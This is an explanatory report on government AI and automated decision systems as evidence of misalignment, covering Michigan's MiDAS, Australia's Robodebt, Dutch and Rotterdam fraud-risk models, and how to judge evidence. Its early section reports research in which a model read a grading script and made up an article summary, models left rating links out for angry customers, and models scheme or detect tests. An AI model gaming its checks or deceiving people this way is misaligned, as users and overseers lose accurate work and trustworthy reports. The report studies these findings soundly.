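# Government AI deployments as evidence of real-world misalignment

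## What counts as evidence of misalignment in a government AI system

Governments now use AI to choose which benefit claims to check, draft notes of medical consultations, suggest diagnoses and answer farmers' questions about subsidies. Some of these systems are statistical models with fewer than twenty variables. Others are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which increasingly carry out tasks in other software. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in the official inventory for 2025, of which 1,818 were deployed or being piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies had left out some of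 the required information about risk controls for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed.

Government AI deployments interest researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because much of the evidence about systems that pursue the wrong objective comes from laboratory experiments. A government programme has real users, real stakes and, in principle, written records. But a bad decision by an agency that uses AI is weak evidence of misalignment by itself, because the cause may have been an ordinary software bug, a careless caseworker or a harsh law.

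### The terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its designers or the public it serves intended. For example, a benefits chatbot would be misaligned if it talked eligible people out of claiming because short conversations earned it better scores.

A misspecified objective is a target, rule or payment formula that differs from the real goal, so that meeting it can do harm. France's family-benefit offices, the Caf, are an example. They pay 13.8 million households a month, and their stated aim is to pay each one the right amount at the right time. The statistical model that helps them choose files to check targets only overpayments of at least €600 that have run for at least six months, not underpayments. The Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) defends this choice by noting that overpayments are more common, and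 estimates that 60% of them remain uncorrected after two years, against 10% of underpayments. It adds that inspectors check as much as possible of each file they open, and that a quarter of the money corrected through checks of all kinds is owed to claimants.

This defence is reasonable, and it shows why a gap between target and goal is not enough to establish misalignment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could fail, states this formally. Let $G_H(\pi)$ be the expected score of a way of acting, $\pi$, on the real human objective, and $G_S(\pi)$ its expected score on the criterion that the designers wrote down. A difference between $G_S$ and $G_H$ is a consequential defect only if optimizing $G_S$ can select behaviour that violates what people required. For the Caf, the question is whether ranking files by likely overpayment leaves underpaid households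 unpaid when another ranking would have found them. Answering it requires data on outcomes, since the wording of the target is not enough to settle it.

In specification gaming, a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it still scores highly on an evaluation function. In one test that resembles office work, a model had to complete a set of written tasks and save the answers, but one of the files was empty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading script, which checked only the format of the answers, and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. The public-service equivalent would be an assistant that makes up a plausible income for a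 benefit claim because the form rejects blanks.

Every frontier model in the study gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. In one setting, the researchers told a model to send each customer a link for rating its service, then measured how much more often it left the link out for angry customers than for contented ones. Any public body that judges its chatbot by user ratings has set up a similar situation. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may behave differently, but the study suggests a cause that could persist, which is extra reinforcement learning for reasoning (training that rewards high-scoring answers). In four pairs of openly available models, the version with this extra training gamed its instructions 32% to 170% more often.

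Overreliance is a human failure in which people accept a wrong AI output that they could have corrected. For example, a doctor who has just prescribed the right dose might sign an AI-drafted note that lists the wrong one. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. The distinction matters because someone in a busy office may doubt a tool and still accept its output to save time.

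Finally, a harmful failure is an error by an AI system, whatever its cause, that injures someone or deprives them of money, care or rights. If a document-reading system misreads a payslip and a family loses its housing benefit as a result, that is a harmful failure even if all the system's objectives were correct.

One case can involve all of these. Suppose a hospital wants accurate notes but pays for a note-taking tool by the completed note (a misspecified objective). Half a minute of a recording is inaudible, but the template requires an entry under every heading, so the model invents one (specification gaming and misalignment). The doctor is running late and signs the note (overreliance). The patient then gets a drug she is allergic to (harmful failure). An incident form that reads "AI error" would be true but nearly useless, because a better model would fix only one of these problems.

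### The narrow and the broad view of misalignment

Researchers disagree about what counts as misalignment. On the narrow view, only a model's own pursuit of an unintended goal counts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at Google DeepMind, defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the intent of its developer. It distinguishes this from mistakes, where the system does not know that harm will follow. Its example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The paper also excludes structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organizations and systems, and which could not have been prevented by changing only one of them.

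"Knowingly" is broader here than in ordinary use. It includes a bias that training has made instinctive, and even a model that training has led to sincerely believe that its developer is wrong and the harmful act is good. The invented summary would probably qualify as the relevant kind of behaviour because the model had read the grading script, although nobody was harmed.

On the broad view, a rule or payment formula that captures the wrong goal counts too. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) borrows from the economics of delegation, in which a principal hands a task to an agent who may not serve the principal's interests. In this framework, misalignment can arise in three ways: the objective may be a poor proxy for the goal, the people in charge may be unable to see or verify what the system does, or the system may serve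 one group at the expense of another. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, where historical arrest data stand in for crime and the communities most affected are least able to get the model corrected.

Much of the disagreement over what counts as misalignment comes from people using the word for different purposes. Shah and colleagues group risks by remedy, with oversight and containment for a system that knowingly works against its developer and ordinary safety engineering for mistakes. They acknowledge that their definition covers only a subset of what the literature has called alignment. LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, and for whom, which is a question of governance.

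Both definitions have problems when applied to government systems. The narrow one judges a system by its developer's intent, so a system that does exactly what a ministry ordered cannot be misaligned, even if it wrongs many claimants. The broad one risks covering too much. If an imbalance of information between people and a machine is enough to create an alignment problem, then every agency that buys software it cannot inspect has one, and the term no longer distinguishes the cases that need attention.

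The two views also require different evidence. For the narrow view, an investigator needs a record of what information the model had and what it did, and some sign that it acted against an intention it had enough information to recognise. A wrongful debt notice shows none of this. For the broad view, an investigator needs the design documents, the contract and the payment terms, together with outcome data showing that people lost out when the system met its target.

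The following sections label cases on this basis. "Narrow" means that the model itself pursued an unintended goal, which also counts as misalignment on the broad view. "Broad only" means that the wrong goal lay in a rule, target or formula, as with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that averaged people's income to raise welfare debts against them. This report classes cases that fit neither label as overreliance or plain harmful failure.

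### Deployment-first

Deployment-first means putting a system into wide public use before anyone has measured its effects, and learning from that use. The largest examples are in health services. In December 2025 an Indian member of parliament asked whether the government had assessed the diagnostic efficiency of its AI tools. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare replied in *AI Based Diagnostic Tools in Healthcare* (2025). The ministry reported that software that suggests diagnoses on the national telemedicine service had been used in 282 million consultations since April 2023, but gave no measure of whether the suggestions were right. It did report a result for a tool that screens for tuberculosis by the sound of a cough, which found 12–16% more cases than conventional screening.

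England is also adopting medical AI quickly. In July 2026 the health service announced an AI triage tool that directs patients to a family doctor, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care, and it plans to offer the tool to every NHS App user by April 2028. The evidence in NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* is a trial at one practice in Sussex, where 29% fewer people queued on the phone and satisfaction held steady. The drop in phone queues does not show how many patients the tool sent to the wrong place. AI note-taking is further along. HSJ's *NHSE region signs AI scribe deal covering 15 trusts* reports a single regional deployment for 70,000 clinicians. Hospitals and practices can choose from a national registry of 19 suppliers, which NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) describes as "self-certified".

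In welfare, the Caf fit the pattern only in part. In 2024 their model prompted 166,000 checks, which were under 1% of all checks but 46% of on-site inspections, the most intrusive kind. The agency built the model on random audits, so it had good data on errors before launch. But in *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, calls the evaluation of the model's effects on the people it singles out deficient. In agriculture, India has deployed an assistant for farmers, Kisan e-Mitra. The Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Rural India* (2026) presents it amid a shift from pilots to "system-wide implementation" but gives no user numbers.

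The plainest argument for deploying AI without waiting for further study is that the benefits arrive sooner. NHS England reports that doctors in one London emergency department saved an average of 47 minutes a shift with AI notes. Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a 27% fall in adverse tuberculosis outcomes in India after the introduction of a tool that flags patients at high risk of treatment failure. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from other changes in the programme, but if the tool caused even part of the fall, delaying it would have led to more deaths or worse health. Visible results may also help later projects. Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* argues that uptake accelerates when people see tangible benefits and clear protections.

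Laboratory tests may miss real conditions. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists five weaknesses of experiments on scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. First, a model may detect the test and change its behaviour. Second, the set-up may be a toy, or may nudge the model towards bad conduct. Third, many experiments produce anecdotes and test no hypothesis. Fourth, they tend to show what a model can do under deliberate prompting rather than what it is inclined to do. Fifth, they cannot show how common a behaviour is outside the laboratory. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, which worsens the first problem.

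However, claimants and patients suffer the harm that agencies learn from, usually without having agreed to take part and sometimes without knowing that an AI system was involved. Agencies also often start projects for reasons other than evidence of benefit. In OECD's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence in Social Security*, 15 of 22 EU countries said that political or executive directives guide their decisions to invest in AI, and 9 cited evidence of potential savings or efficiency. And agencies may never learn from the projects. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 200 government uses, found that agencies often adopt tools piecemeal, with no mechanism for drawing lessons from them.

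That finding does the most damage to the case for deploying first. The laboratory argument establishes that some things can only be learned in the field, but it doesn't justify field use that nobody measures. Staged deployment, which Shah and colleagues recommend as a safeguard against AI mistakes, is a middle course, and governments know how to do it. When France began to pre-fill benefit claimants' income declarations, it started with five local offices in October 2024 and extended the change to the rest of the country from March 2025.

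### Five tests of usable evidence

Whether a deployment can teach anything depends on what someone can establish afterwards. Every later case faces the same five tests:

1. Investigators can trace the failure to the AI system.
2. They know the right answer, from a source independent of the system.
3. They know the exposure: how many people, decisions or conversations the harm could have touched.
4. The records survive.
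5. Someone outside the agency can examine them.

A case that fails some of these criteria can still be a reason to act. One well-documented injury is enough to justify switching a system off, but it doesn't show how often such injuries happen or whether the next system will cause them too.

An AI system's presence is not enough to establish the cause of a failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends that investigators separate faults of specification, learning and execution, and the interactions among them, before they blame the objective. The difficulty varies with the technology. The Caf's model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors. The agency has published the weights, so an outsider with the file could in principle repeat the calculation. Brookings notes that with more opaque systems, the reasoning behind a denied benefit may be hard to explain or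 even reproduce.

Finding the right answer usually requires a random audit, in which auditors fully check randomly chosen cases, whether or not the system flagged them. Checking only the files the model flags can expose its false alarms, but not the problems it missed in other files. The Caf audit 6,000 random files a year. In the two years of audits used to build the current model, 18% of files contained the kind of overpayment it targets, a base rate that targeted checks could not have measured.

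Studies of overreliance also need a correct answer to compare with the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice, and warns against using agreement with the AI alone as the measure. An official who approves every recommendation from a fairly accurate system will be right most of the time without exercising any judgement. An override rate, the share of AI recommendations that the responsible official does not follow, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which recommendations were wrong. For personal or ethical advice, there may be no agreed right answer, which Ibrahim and colleagues consider one of the main obstacles to measurement.

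Estimates of exposure can easily be wrong by a large factor. The 282 million Indian consultations all used the software's standard form for recording complaints, but by the government's count AI-recommended diagnoses aided only 12 million patients. Dividing the number of misdiagnoses by the larger figure would understate the failure rate more than twentyfold. When exposure is unknown, researchers use substitutes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 698 scheming-related incidents from transcripts that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period. To check that this wasn't just because more people were discussing scheming, the researchers compared it with the number of posts on the subject, which rose 1.7-fold. The comparison is sensible, but it doesn't give a rate per conversation.

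The records that matter are logs of the input, the output, the system version, the time, and what the user then did. The Caf's risk scores show why the version and time are needed. Until March 2027, each household's score blends two models, one for months before the pre-filled declarations and one for months after, and the second model's weight grows every month. The same file can therefore score differently in May and September even if the household's circumstances haven't changed, and without the date nobody could reconstruct why an inspector called. For chatbots, the equivalent record is the transcript, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues value because it preserves the interaction itself rather than someone's later description of it.

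The last test is outside access, which an agency can fail even if it passes every other test. Economists call this problem non-verifiability, which LaCroix summarizes as a situation where the parties can observe what happened but a court or regulator cannot verify it. In a French lawsuit against the national fund behind the Caf, the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that the fund had published the code of its new model on 15 January 2026. Five days later, the group says, the fund filed a brief that still defended the secrecy of the version in dispute, so the published code is of little help to a household that the older model picked out.

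## Automated debt and fraud findings in Michigan and Australia

Lawsuits and a public inquiry have made public internal files from two government systems that wrongly accused many people. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to make fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme known as Robodebt to raise welfare debts from July 2015 to November 2019. Both applied fixed rules, whereas later fraud-risk systems in Europe learned their scores from data. A federal judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. The two cases are easier to interpret because anyone can read the rules, so the main question is whether the rules served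 the right goal.

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into a fraud finding

According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, MiDAS first compared the wages that employers reported each quarter with the benefits that the same people had received. The agency asked employers to break those wages down by week. If an employer did not, the software divided the total evenly across the quarter's 13 weeks. If a waiter earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other eight, MiDAS would treat him as having earned $500 in every week that he was claiming.

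A mismatch triggered a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers to the second question. Because MiDAS searched six years of claims, it often contacted people who had stopped claiming and had little reason to check their online accounts. The email alerts did not mention fraud. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, MiDAS kept sending mail to the same addresses.

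The software then applied "logic trees", or chains of if-then rules. If a claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the rules produced a finding of intentional fraud. They did the same if the claimant ticked "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or certified the claim, even if the claimant had also denied giving false information on purpose. Michigan law requires an intentional and material misrepresentation for a finding of fraud, but MiDAS had no way to assess intent. The US Department of Labor reviewed a set of intentional-fraud cases and found that most were based on an unreturned questionnaire.

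A fraud finding multiplied the debt. For overpayments of $500 or more the penalty was four times the sum overpaid, and the total accrued interest at 1% a month. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that MiDAS demanded payment and intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could take money from wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal lawsuit, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty because she had not answered a questionnaire in her online account. (She later admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails.)

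Staff could carry out every step except generating the questionnaire. But they decided cases using the same logic trees as the automated system, so their decisions were not necessarily independent of it.

### What the reviews of MiDAS measured

In 2016 the agency and the US Department of Labor re-examined some of the findings. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that reviewers looked at 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged as fraud and found that 20,965 were not fraudulent. Commentators still quote the resulting 93% error rate.

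The complete review produced a lower figure, with about 70% of findings reversed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The computer alone had resolved 40,195 of them, and reviewers reversed 85% of those findings. In the other 22,589, the computer had opened the case and passed it to an investigator, and reviewers reversed 44%. That rate may be lower because investigators caught some errors, but they may also have received a different mix of cases.

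According to the Talent Investment Agency, most reversals involved people who had received money to which they were not entitled but had not meant to commit fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to respond. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down an earlier batch of 6,872 reversals, all from cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Reviewers reversed these cases unless the employer could supply weekly wage figures, which were often hard to get.

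The reversal rate is therefore best read as the share of accusations the agency could not support. Failing to support an accusation is serious when the accusation is fraud and the penalty is four times the debt. But only a random audit could have shown how many claimants were overpaid or how much fraud MiDAS missed.

It is also unclear how many findings the computer made. The agency once estimated that 14.8% of its fraud determinations might have come from "auto-adjudication", as one group of plaintiffs used the term. In its final review, the agency classed 64% of the cases covered as resolved by computer. The district court noted that the parties did not use "auto-adjudication" consistently.

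The system's log helped show whether a person or the software had acted in individual cases. MiDAS recorded each stage with the name of whoever had moved the case forward, or the word "batch" if the software had done so. An agency witness reviewed the file of one plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, and concluded that an examiner had made the fraud determinations. But the district court pointed out that "batch" appeared beside the decisive stages, which had passed within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Without the log, the court would have had little basis for doubting the agency's account.

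### How Robodebt turned annual income into fortnightly debts

Australian welfare payments depend on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's income data covered longer periods. Robodebt compared the tax data with the income people had reported while claiming. If the two differed and the person did not supply other evidence such as payslips, the department spread the income evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit. Michigan used the same shortcut, called income averaging, with quarterly wages.

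An example with invented rates shows the problem. Let $y$ be a person's earnings in a fortnight, and suppose that the full benefit is $500, the first $100 of earnings makes no difference, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. The entitlement for that fortnight is then

$$E(y)=\max\bigl(0,\;500-0.5\,\max(0,\;y-100)\bigr).$$

A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

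| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Entitlement per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Entitlement over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit she received | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

She owes nothing but receives a bill for $5,850. Averaging can also miss a real debt, because it works only if earnings are steady. If a man claims all year and hides $1,000 he earned in one fortnight, he has been overpaid by $450. But his average earnings are only $38 a fortnight, which is below the $100 threshold, so the calculation shows no debt.

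Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to earn the same amount every fortnight. Averaging is especially error-prone for students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide and a summer job can fall outside the months when they receive benefits.

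The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. It found that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

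Officials had warnings before the scheme began. Bill Shorten told parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the initial legal advice was that the scheme did not accord with the legislation. Shorten was a minister in the government that replaced the one responsible, so he had a political interest in saying so. But the anti-corruption inquiry described below also found that an official misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet.

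### The objectives that the systems met

MiDAS did well on the measures its backers cared about. The agency wanted to prevent fraud and replace a third of its staff through automation, according to Tech Policy Press' *DOGE Plan to Push AI Across the US Federal Government* (2025). Suspected fraud cases rose fivefold and the agency's revenue rose 23-fold. An official who looked only at these figures could have concluded that the old staff had been missing most of the fraud. But MiDAS did not meet the goal of paying people what they were due and punishing only those who had meant to deceive.

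Robodebt entered the 2015 budget as a savings measure intended to recover overpayments. Because income averaging produced debts whether or not an overpayment had occurred, no one could tell from the amount of debt raised whether the scheme was working. The Royal Commission later recommended that agencies document the assumptions and data behind such budget measures so that the finance department can test them.

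In the end the scheme did not even save money. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Two class-action settlements account for about A$660 million. The remainder roughly equals the value of the debts, which the government had to refund or cancel.

### Misalignment or obedient rules?

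Sharon Moffet-Massey, who ran the Michigan agency from April 2014, testified that MiDAS had the occasional hiccup but "did what we thought it was to do" (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*). If she was right, MiDAS was not misaligned on the narrow view, which requires a system to act knowingly against its developer's intent. Its logic trees had no goal of their own, and an agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled them. The Australian formula, which divided a year's income by 26, also had no goal of its own.

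On the broad view, these systems were misaligned if their rules captured the wrong goal. Both intended goals were already written into law, so critics did not have to invent a standard afterward. Michigan's statute made intent part of the definition of fraud, and Australian law tied benefits to income in particular fortnights. Both cases also meet the stricter test from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, because the systems met their targets partly by wronging people. For example, a rule that counts silence as fraud raises the number of fraud findings by accusing people who never opened a letter.

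An objection that is harder to answer is that some officials may have wanted these results. Michigan's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive. It also suggested reducing the number of questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud. The agency's new form went further by no longer telling claimants that failing to reply would result in a fraud finding. If the aim was to accuse more people, the software worked as intended, and the right criticism is of the policy.

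The evidence is mixed on whether MiDAS did what the agency's managers wanted. CSG recommended clearer questions and having an examiner review each proposed decision, but the agency did not follow that advice. Moffet-Massey switched off automatic fraud decisions after staff alerted her that the system was finding fraud too often, which suggests that she had not wanted so many findings. LaCroix's question, "aligned for whom?", is relevant because MiDAS was close to what the managers had asked for but far from what the legislature had enacted and what claimants were owed.

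These cases therefore belong under "broad only". They are good evidence that a public body can automate a bad target and mistake the results for success, but they provide no evidence about how a learning system might acquire an unintended goal. Better technology would not have solved the problem, since a more capable system with the same target could have billed more people. Ordinary software that used actual weekly or fortnightly earnings, and left a person to judge intent, would have avoided most of the harm described here.

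### Compensation and accountability

In June 2026 Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement of A$548.5 million, the largest in an Australian class action. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News explains that a settlement of A$112 million in 2021 had not taken account of evidence the Royal Commission later uncovered. In August, Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that financed the case had appealed over its share.

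Parliament then addressed the risk that compensation would count as income and affect recipients' benefits. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a plan to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill as passed by 18 September.

Holding individuals accountable took longer and produced less. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* recounts that the NACC first declined to investigate, but its inspector found that decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest. The investigation began in April 2025. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It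 found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department in 2015 during preparation of the cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The NACC did not refer either to prosecutors because key admissions made to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial, and it judged that the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

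Michigan began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017. In July 2022, the state's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that wrongly accused claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The Associated Press article *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022) described the ruling as new legal ground.

In the federal case, the district court refused to let the claimants sue as a class, partly because their cases had gone through different mixtures of automated and human steps. In 2023 an appeals court held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that Moffet-Massey and another supervisor were immune from the four remaining plaintiffs' claims. It reasoned that those plaintiffs had received some notice and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and that no earlier case had clearly established that the procedure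 was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

Michigan did change the law. It now prohibits fraud determinations based solely on discrepancies that a computer has identified.

### How the failures came to light

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the Michigan agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". The record does not establish when he gave it or to which director. The first dated outside challenge was a lawsuit in April 2015, 18 months after launch. In July the state's Auditor General criticised the handling of undeliverable mail, a sign that many people were not receiving the accusations against them. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August, 22 months after launch.

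The shutdown came well before anyone had measured the damage. In September 2015 a federal official warned Moffet-Massey that an automated system may not make fraud determinations, and she replied that agency staff had found no such rule. The US Department of Labor issued formal findings against the agency in November. In April 2016 a fuller audit by the Auditor General criticised the agency for failing to obtain or consider supporting information and to give claimants the facts behind its accusations. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93% figure that December, 38 months after launch, along with a congressman's demand for a review of every case. The agency agreed to that review, and a court settlement in February 2017 also required it to review automated findings. Much of what is known about the consultant's advice and the staff warnings came later, from documents and testimony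 in the federal lawsuit.

Appeals could have provided an earlier warning, but few people used them. Only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, about 7%, were resolved on appeal. Many claimants learned of the finding after the 30-day appeal deadline had passed, so the low number of appeals was partly a result of the failure itself and not a reliable sign that the findings were accurate. The share of appeals that succeed is more informative, though it needs a baseline. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency decisions they heard, but that figure covers every kind of case, and hearings often bring out new facts.

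From 2016, by Shorten's account, Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal made a series of decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging. These independent rulings on actual cases were the closest thing to ground truth that the scheme produced. But first-level decisions were not published, and would have become public only if the government had appealed to the tribunal's second level, which it did not do. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and continued averaging. Each successful claimant escaped a debt, but journalists and other claimants had no easy way to see how often the government was losing.

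Public criticism was nonetheless heavy by the end of 2016, about 17 months after launch, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. In early 2017 the Ombudsman opened the investigation that Wilson misled. In 2018 the head of the Department of Human Services raised doubts about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, 52 months after launch, roughly 35 months after the criticism had become widespread, and at least as long after the tribunal's first adverse decisions.

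The Royal Commission had to reconstruct all this afterwards from more than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Several of its recommendations would expose a similar failure sooner. It recommended that senior officials receive tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on social security. It also proposed letting independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and giving a public body the power to audit them. To protect investigations like the one in 2017, it recommended legally requiring departments to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman.

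## Fraud-risk models in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

Michigan and Australia wrote their rules by hand, but several Dutch and British agencies have used machine learning, in which software learns from past cases which features tend to accompany fraud or error. The labels on those cases, such as "fraud" or "no fraud", then define the model's objective. If officials looked for fraud in the wrong places, the model learns their mistake from the labels, and reading its code will not reveal it.

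### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and ordered them to repay large sums. Some families could no longer pay their rent or mortgage and lost their homes. The tax authority chose whom to investigate partly by using a machine-learning model that scored the risk of fraud from inputs including income and whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a loop in which the model kept adjusting itself based on experience, without meaningful human oversight, and flagged non-Dutch nationals more often.

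The scandal came to light in 2019 and shaped how Dutch courts, journalists and city governments saw later systems. But the scandal is weak evidence about the model. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, notes that the extent of the model's role remains unclear, and officials also selected parents in other ways. The main criticisms are of the model's inputs and design, and they do not show how often its flags were wrong or how much of the harm would have happened without it.

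In February 2020 the Hague District Court stopped SyRI, a separate system that linked government records to find possible fraudsters. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* quotes the court's concern that SyRI might inadvertently create links based on bias, such as an immigration background.

### How outsiders obtained Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. The model combined 500 decision trees, each a short chain of questions, to turn 315 facts about a person into a score between 0 and 1. These facts included age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on matters such as physical appearance. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients. Some only had to send in bank statements,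 but others received home visits in which inspectors reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

The training data came from people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception, so the model learned to predict rule-breaking of either kind.

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the system. It sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe, and Rotterdam was the only city among dozens to hand over so much. The city first released the source code, the list of variables and its own performance evaluations, and later the trained model file. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The journalists found that the web file containing the charts also held the underlying records, without names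 or phone numbers. Rotterdam confirmed it had disclosed them by accident.

The journalists used the model and the records to run experiments. In one, they made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. Because nothing else differed, any difference in scores came from gender. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to score in the top tenth as people with strong Dutch. When the journalists combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to qualify for investigation as a single Dutch man.

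These tests show what the model responded to, but not whether those responses were mistaken. The city withheld the labels, so the journalists could not check whether the groups with high scores had broken the rules more often. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing".

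Age had by far the largest effect on the score, and young people scored highest. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the model over-selected certain groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city changed the variables four times, then suspended the model in 2021. By then, external auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

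### The selective-labels problem

The training data for Rotterdam's model overstated how often people broke the rules, because much of it came from people already under suspicion, for instance after an anonymous tip. Around 50% of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those the city investigated at random.

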